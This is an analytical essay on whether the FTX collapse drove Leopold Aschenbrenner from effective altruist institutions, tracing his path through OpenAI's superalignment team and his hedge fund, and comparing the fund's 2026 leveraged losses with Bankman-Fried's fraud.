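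In hindsight, MacAskill identified two odd moments in 2022. Midway through the year, Bankman-Fried told Beckstead that he wanted to give less than planned, although he still meant to give about $100 million over the following year. This did not seem suspicious because the cryptocurrency market had fallen. On a visit to the Bahamas in September, MacAskill learned from the writer Michael Lewis that FTX was seeking money from Saudi investors. He found this strange enough to ask Nishad Singh, FTX's head of engineering, whether anything was wrong with the company. Singh said no. He later pleaded guilty, though MacAskill is unsure how much Singh knew at the time.

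Effective Ventures hired a law firm to investigate its relationship with FTX. In December 2023, the charity reported that the inquiry had found no evidence that anyone there, including its trustees, knew of the fraud. MacAskill and Beckstead had both been trustees, so the finding covers them, but Effective Ventures kept the details confidential and the inquiry was not about the Future Fund. Goldman wrote in 2025 that there is no evidence that anyone who worked at the fund knew the money was stolen or did anything illegal.

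None of the warnings about Alameda can be traced to Aschenbrenner. Vaughan named Beckstead and MacAskill, who had been prominent in the movement for years. Aschenbrenner was a teenage student when Alameda's staff quit.

### Aschenbrenner's account of Bankman-Fried

Aschenbrenner gave his account to Patel in June 2024, after Bankman-Fried had been convicted and sentenced. He said he had not known that Bankman-Fried was a fraud and would never have worked at the Future Fund if he had, but that he had known him to be "extremely risk-taking, narcissistic" and intolerant of disagreement. By the end, he said, the two did not get along. Bankman-Fried liked some biosecurity grants because they were "cool and flashy", and was unhappy when Aschenbrenner pointed out that they were not cost-effective.

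Aschenbrenner thought that he, like people in general, had tended to excuse bad behaviour in successful chief executives as something that came with success. He now believed it was worth paying close attention to the character of the people one works for, because this can prevent a lot of pain later.

By the time Aschenbrenner said this, calling Bankman-Fried a narcissist carried no risk, and it was flattering to say he had stood up to him. Parts of his account have some support, though. MacAskill told Greenberg that Bankman-Fried was "bad at disagreement" and treated it more like a contest for status. He also recalled that Bankman-Fried grew more arrogant during 2022 and did not let other people's disagreement change his mind. In November 2022, the former Alameda employees had described the appetite for risk. MacAskill was Aschenbrenner's colleague and was also speaking after the fact, so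 the two men's accounts are not fully independent, but they agree closely on how Bankman-Fried behaved.

Aschenbrenner is the only source for the quarrel over biosecurity. He named no grants, and the fund's June update does not mention any disagreement about biosecurity. His story is plausible, because MacAskill also remembers Bankman-Fried taking part in group discussions of the foundation's strategy and priorities. But it complicates Aschenbrenner's statement that the team was separate from the business. The fund may have had no role in running FTX, but its donor evidently had opinions about particular grants and resented being contradicted.

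## Whether the collapse moved Aschenbrenner away from effective altruist institutions

The FTX collapse cost Aschenbrenner his job at an EA funder, but there is little evidence that it drove him away from the movement's organisations. After the Future Fund closed, he worked at OpenAI and then started his own hedge fund, neither of which is an EA institution. His decision not to return to one seems to have had more to do with what he came to believe about AI in 2023 than with the collapse.

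### From OpenAI to a hedge fund

In 2023 Aschenbrenner joined OpenAI's new superalignment team, which was looking for ways to control AI systems far more capable than people. As he explained to Patel, AI companies relied heavily on reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training steers it towards the kind they prefer. The method fails when the model produces work that the raters cannot judge, such as a million lines of complicated code, so the team's task was to find a replacement.

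OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in April 2024, officially for leaking internal information. He said the supposed leak was a brainstorming document about preparing for AGI, which he had shared with three outside researchers for feedback. He had first removed a reference to a future computing cluster, and he said colleagues often shared safety ideas this way. When he asked what had been confidential, OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028.

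He blamed his dismissal largely on an earlier memo, in which he called OpenAI's security "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing its models or research secrets. After a major security incident, he sent the memo to a couple of board members and received a formal warning. He told Patel that OpenAI cited this warning as the reason it fired him over the leak instead of warning him again. Goldman reports that an OpenAI spokesperson said his security concerns "did not lead to his separation".

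Two months later he published *Situational Awareness*, in which he called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". He reached that date by extending trends in computing power and algorithms. He compared OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, to a preschooler and GPT-4, released in 2023, to a smart high-school student, and expected another jump of that size by 2027 or 2028.

He also argued that the US government would have to lead the final effort. He told Patel that he pictured a partnership with companies, similar to Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that sped up the production of covid vaccines. He thought that start-ups in a commercial race were not fit to handle weapons of mass destruction, and that China might steal whatever they built. He trusted a sane chain of command more than slow regulation, because safety decisions might have to be made within months and on poor information.

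He launched the hedge fund at the same time, with money from Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe, and the technology investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross. He expected capital to matter a great deal in the decade after AGI. He also wanted independence, because almost everyone who he thought understood AI worked in a lab or held some other position that stopped them from speaking freely. He had already turned down OpenAI equity worth close to a million dollars because getting it required signing a non-disclosure agreement.

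### What commentators have claimed

Most writers mention FTX only as an item on Aschenbrenner's CV. The Decoder and NDTV's *He Was Called The "Nostradamus" Of AI, Then His Fund Lost Billions* both list the Future Fund among his former jobs, but neither suggests that FTX changed him. The critics whom Son quoted used his work for Bankman-Fried to question his fitness to run a hedge fund, not to explain why he left EA institutions.

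The sources Goldman interviewed in October 2025 did describe a rift, but they traced it to the essay and the hedge fund. A former OpenAI governance researcher told her that some people who worry about existential risk now dislike Aschenbrenner and "basically think he sold out". They felt he had turned their arguments for caution and regulation into a sales pitch. Other safety researchers agreed with most of his predictions and saw value in spreading them.

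A former strategist in the EA community told Goldman that many people there were "annoyed with" Aschenbrenner for promoting the idea of a race to AGI, which could become a self-fulfilling prophecy. The strategist accepted that effective altruists can justify making money in order to give it away, but argued that Aschenbrenner's fund was large enough to be "meaningfully providing capital". This objection applies less to existing shares bought on a stock exchange, because the buyer pays the previous owner rather than the company, although a higher share price does make it cheaper for the company to raise money later.

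Another of Goldman's sources, a former OpenAI researcher, thought Aschenbrenner either had stopped taking existential risk seriously or was "arguably being disingenuous". But his stated views are at least consistent, since someone who holds them can fear AI and still want the United States to build it first. He told Patel that aligning superhuman AI was an important and solvable problem, that an international race would be terrible for safety, and that he was not convinced there was any path other than a government-led project.

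The journalist Max Read came closest to a causal claim in *A new A.I. influencer is producing some of the most criminal charts*, written the week the essay appeared. He argued that Silicon Valley's investors had grown contemptuous of effective altruism and its focus on existential risk, which now seemed to hold back their ambitions, and that they were hawkish on China and enthusiastic about defence businesses. In his view, this gave an ambitious young man who had worked mostly in AI safety a reason to recast his interests as national security.

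Read described this as what he might do himself in Aschenbrenner's position, and said he had no idea what had happened at OpenAI. His argument is about an incentive to change one's public image, and he did not attribute the investors' contempt to FTX. None of these writers claims outright that the collapse drove Aschenbrenner away from EA institutions, an idea that rests mainly on the order of events.

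### The hedge fund's losses in 2026

People began discussing FTX again in July 2026, when Aschenbrenner's hedge fund had to sell most of its publicly traded investments within days. He had bought shares in companies that supply AI with chips and data centres, and had bet against software companies that he expected AI to ruin. He had borrowed heavily to enlarge these bets. NDTV reported that some banks had offered to lend the fund four to five times its capital.

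Borrowing multiplies losses as well as gains. A fund with $100 of its own money can borrow another $100 and buy $200 of shares. If the shares fall by a third, they are worth about $133 and the fund still owes $100, so it has lost two thirds of its own money. As the shares fall, the lenders demand more collateral, which is known as a margin call. A fund without enough cash must sell shares, which can push prices down further and bring more margin calls.

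In the second half of July, most of the AI stocks Aschenbrenner favoured fell by more than 30%, while the software stocks he had bet against rose by a similar amount, according to The Free Press' *How to lose 35 billion*. Bets against some shares can protect a fund when the whole market falls, but his were part of the same wager on AI, so he lost on both sides. Citadel, Ken Griffin's hedge fund, bought most of the public portfolio at a discount.

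The fund lost about 67% in July but was still up around 80% for the year. This is consistent with the 439% gain that Aschenbrenner had reported for the first half, since $100 invested in January would have grown to $539 by the end of June and fallen to about $178 by the end of July. Investors who joined at the end of June would have lost two thirds of their money.

The fund probably lost well under the $35 billion that The Free Press gives. That figure is the difference between the fund's peak assets of $45 billion and the roughly $10 billion that remained. CTech, citing Reuters, reports a 67% loss on a public portfolio of roughly $16 billion, which would be about $11 billion. The other $5 billion of that portfolio and the fund's stake of about $5 billion in Anthropic make up the $10 billion that remained. The $45 billion therefore probably included shares bought with loans. When a fund sells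 such shares to repay its lenders, its assets shrink by more than its investors lose.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) then subpoenaed banks for information about the hedge fund's trading. Dina (2026), in *The SEC wants to know who lent Aschenbrenner the money*, cites the New York Times in naming the banks as Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan, Citigroup and Bank of America. The fund said it would cooperate fully with any request from regulators. Fortune's *SEC subpoenas Wall Street banks over Situational Awareness* (2026) notes that an SEC inquiry does not mean the fund is the target, and that it can end without enforcement action. Those reports date from late August, and the SEC does not appear to have accused the fund or Aschenbrenner of anything since.

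### How far the comparison with Bankman-Fried goes

Bankman-Fried and Aschenbrenner both came up through effective altruism and controlled billions of dollars while young, with the backing of well-known investors. Both took very large risks. Bankman-Fried's former colleagues described him as reckless, and Aschenbrenner, who had only eight employees at the time, staked most of a fund on one idea with borrowed money.

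The investor Cliff Asness told The Free Press that the lesson of the losses was "You never go full Kelly". He was referring to the Kelly criterion, a formula for what share of one's money to stake on a repeatable, favourable bet. For example, someone with a 60% chance of winning an even bet should stake 20% each time for the fastest long-run growth. A bettor who regularly stakes more than about twice that will lose money over time, even though every bet is favourable. The formula therefore limits the stake, although The Free Press uses "full Kelly" to mean chasing the highest return with no regard for loss. A fund that borrows heavily to make several bets on the same idea may well exceed the formula's limit, because the bets can all fail together.

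Aschenbrenner knew about this danger. When Patel brought up the poor returns of Peter Thiel's hedge fund in 2024, Aschenbrenner replied that it "blew up" because it was too theoretical. He called avoiding the same outcome "task number one and two" for his own firm. When he told Patel what he had learned from FTX, he talked about judging people's characters and did not extend the lesson to financial risk.

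Bankman-Fried's crime was secretly taking money that FTX was supposed to be keeping for its customers. The comparison fails on that point, because Aschenbrenner's investors gave him money to invest and he lost much of it when the market turned. His lenders could also judge the danger for themselves. According to NDTV, Barclays refused to work with the fund because it was too exposed to a single sector. It is less clear how much of the borrowing the fund's investors knew about, and evidence that he had misled them would make the comparison much stronger.

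After the losses, Aschenbrenner took full responsibility in a letter to investors, although he also blamed short sellers who had targeted his shares. He promised to manage the public portfolio without borrowed money while the firm learned from its mistakes. By November he was discussing a return to borrowing with banks but had not settled on a plan, according to Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch*. The fund had grown to about 30 employees and was looking for a chief risk officer. Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness rebuilt AI exposure ahead of October selloff* reports that it had also rebuilt a substantial portfolio of AI shares and options before another sell-off in October.

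Some effective altruists saw the losses as another case of people trusting a brilliant but inexperienced young man with too much money. Others replied that the hedge fund was not an EA project and that its early investors came from outside the movement. Either way, the losses are evidence about Aschenbrenner's judgement and appetite for risk, but not much evidence about why he stopped working for EA institutions years earlier.

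### Disillusion with the movement's leaders

If Aschenbrenner had lost faith in the movement's leaders, he would probably have criticised them, avoided people from their circle or given up the causes they shared. The best evidence of disillusionment is the lesson about character he described to Patel, but that lesson concerned Bankman-Fried and other chief executives. In that part of the interview he did not mention effective altruism or criticise MacAskill or Beckstead. Many people who stayed in the movement drew the same lesson from FTX.

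Patel was a friend of Aschenbrenner's, and a Future Fund grant of about $20,000 had supported him for six months when he was starting his podcast. He was not a tough interviewer on this subject, and Aschenbrenner may have had complaints about the movement that Patel never asked about. Still, Aschenbrenner passed up an easy chance to criticize effective altruism in public, and if Read was right about Silicon Valley's investors, such criticism would have pleased the people whose money he wanted.

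He did not avoid people from the AI safety world either. He hired Carl Shulman, a forecaster and governance researcher with deep ties to the field, as the hedge fund's director of research. There was a good business reason to hire Shulman, who had also worked at Thiel's hedge fund, Clarium Capital. But Aschenbrenner would be unlikely to have given him such an important job if he had wanted to cut ties with that circle.

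Aschenbrenner still shared the movement's concern with AI alignment after the collapse. In March 2023, four months later, he published an essay called *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, complaining in its title that people were neglecting the problem. He then took a job working on alignment.

### The loss of an employer

A simpler explanation is that his employer ceased to exist. If so, we would expect him to look for other work on the same problems without changing his beliefs much. His move to OpenAI fits this well, since the reasons he gave Patel for joining included no complaint about effective altruism. He said he joined because alignment was important and solvable, OpenAI wanted to make an ambitious effort, and he liked many of the people there.

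EA institutions also had less to offer in early 2023, since the Future Fund's money was gone and Open Philanthropy had paused most new longtermist commitments. Balwit, another member of the team, also ended up at an AI company, Anthropic, and is now chief of staff to its chief executive. This makes Aschenbrenner's move look less like a personal break with the movement, though two people are too few to establish a pattern.

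The loss of his Future Fund job does not explain why Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund in 2024. When OpenAI fired him that year, almost a year and a half after FTX failed, he was again free to work for an EA funder or research group.

### A change of mind about AI

That choice is easier to understand if his views on AI had changed. In that case, one would expect the new views to appear while he was at OpenAI and his disagreements with effective altruists to be about AI strategy, and both happened. He told Patel that AGI stopped being "theoretical, abstract" for him in 2023, because he could now see roughly which computers, methods and people would produce it. Before that, he said, he had thought about AI much as he thought about economic models. The brainstorming document that OpenAI objected to dates from around autumn 2023 and already mentioned AGI by 2027 or 2028, though the superalignment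 team had also announced a four-year plan.

Aschenbrenner had an interest in telling this story, since he was launching a fund that would profit if investors believed AGI was near. Read's suspicion that he had recast himself to please them applies here too. But Aschenbrenner wrote the security memo in 2023, before he had a fund to promote, and he received a warning for it. OpenAI disputes that the memo led to his dismissal, but its spokesperson acknowledged that he raised security concerns with the board. A former colleague also told Goldman that he had given OpenAI's staff a talk that previewed themes from *Situational Awareness*. He may have emphasised national security because investors liked it, but he evidently did not invent the concern to please them.

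His new views also gave him reasons to work elsewhere. If AGI was only a few years away and would become a matter of national power, money and government attention would matter more than they had seemed to in 2022. He told Patel that he felt a duty to the national security of the United States, a more patriotic aim than effective altruism's usual concern for people everywhere. His public case for an American lead annoyed the effective altruists Goldman describes.

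What he learned at OpenAI cannot explain why he went there. OpenAI fired him in April 2024, just short of his first equity date, and Patel put his time there at less than a year, so he probably joined after writing the March 2023 essay. ChatGPT may have influenced him earlier, but OpenAI released it in November 2022, the month FTX failed, so we cannot use the timing of his move to separate the effect of the scandal from that of the sudden excitement about AI. His reasons for starting the hedge fund are better evidence. He told Patel that he wanted more freedom, and he named working in an AI laboratory as the constraint, without mentioning EA funders.
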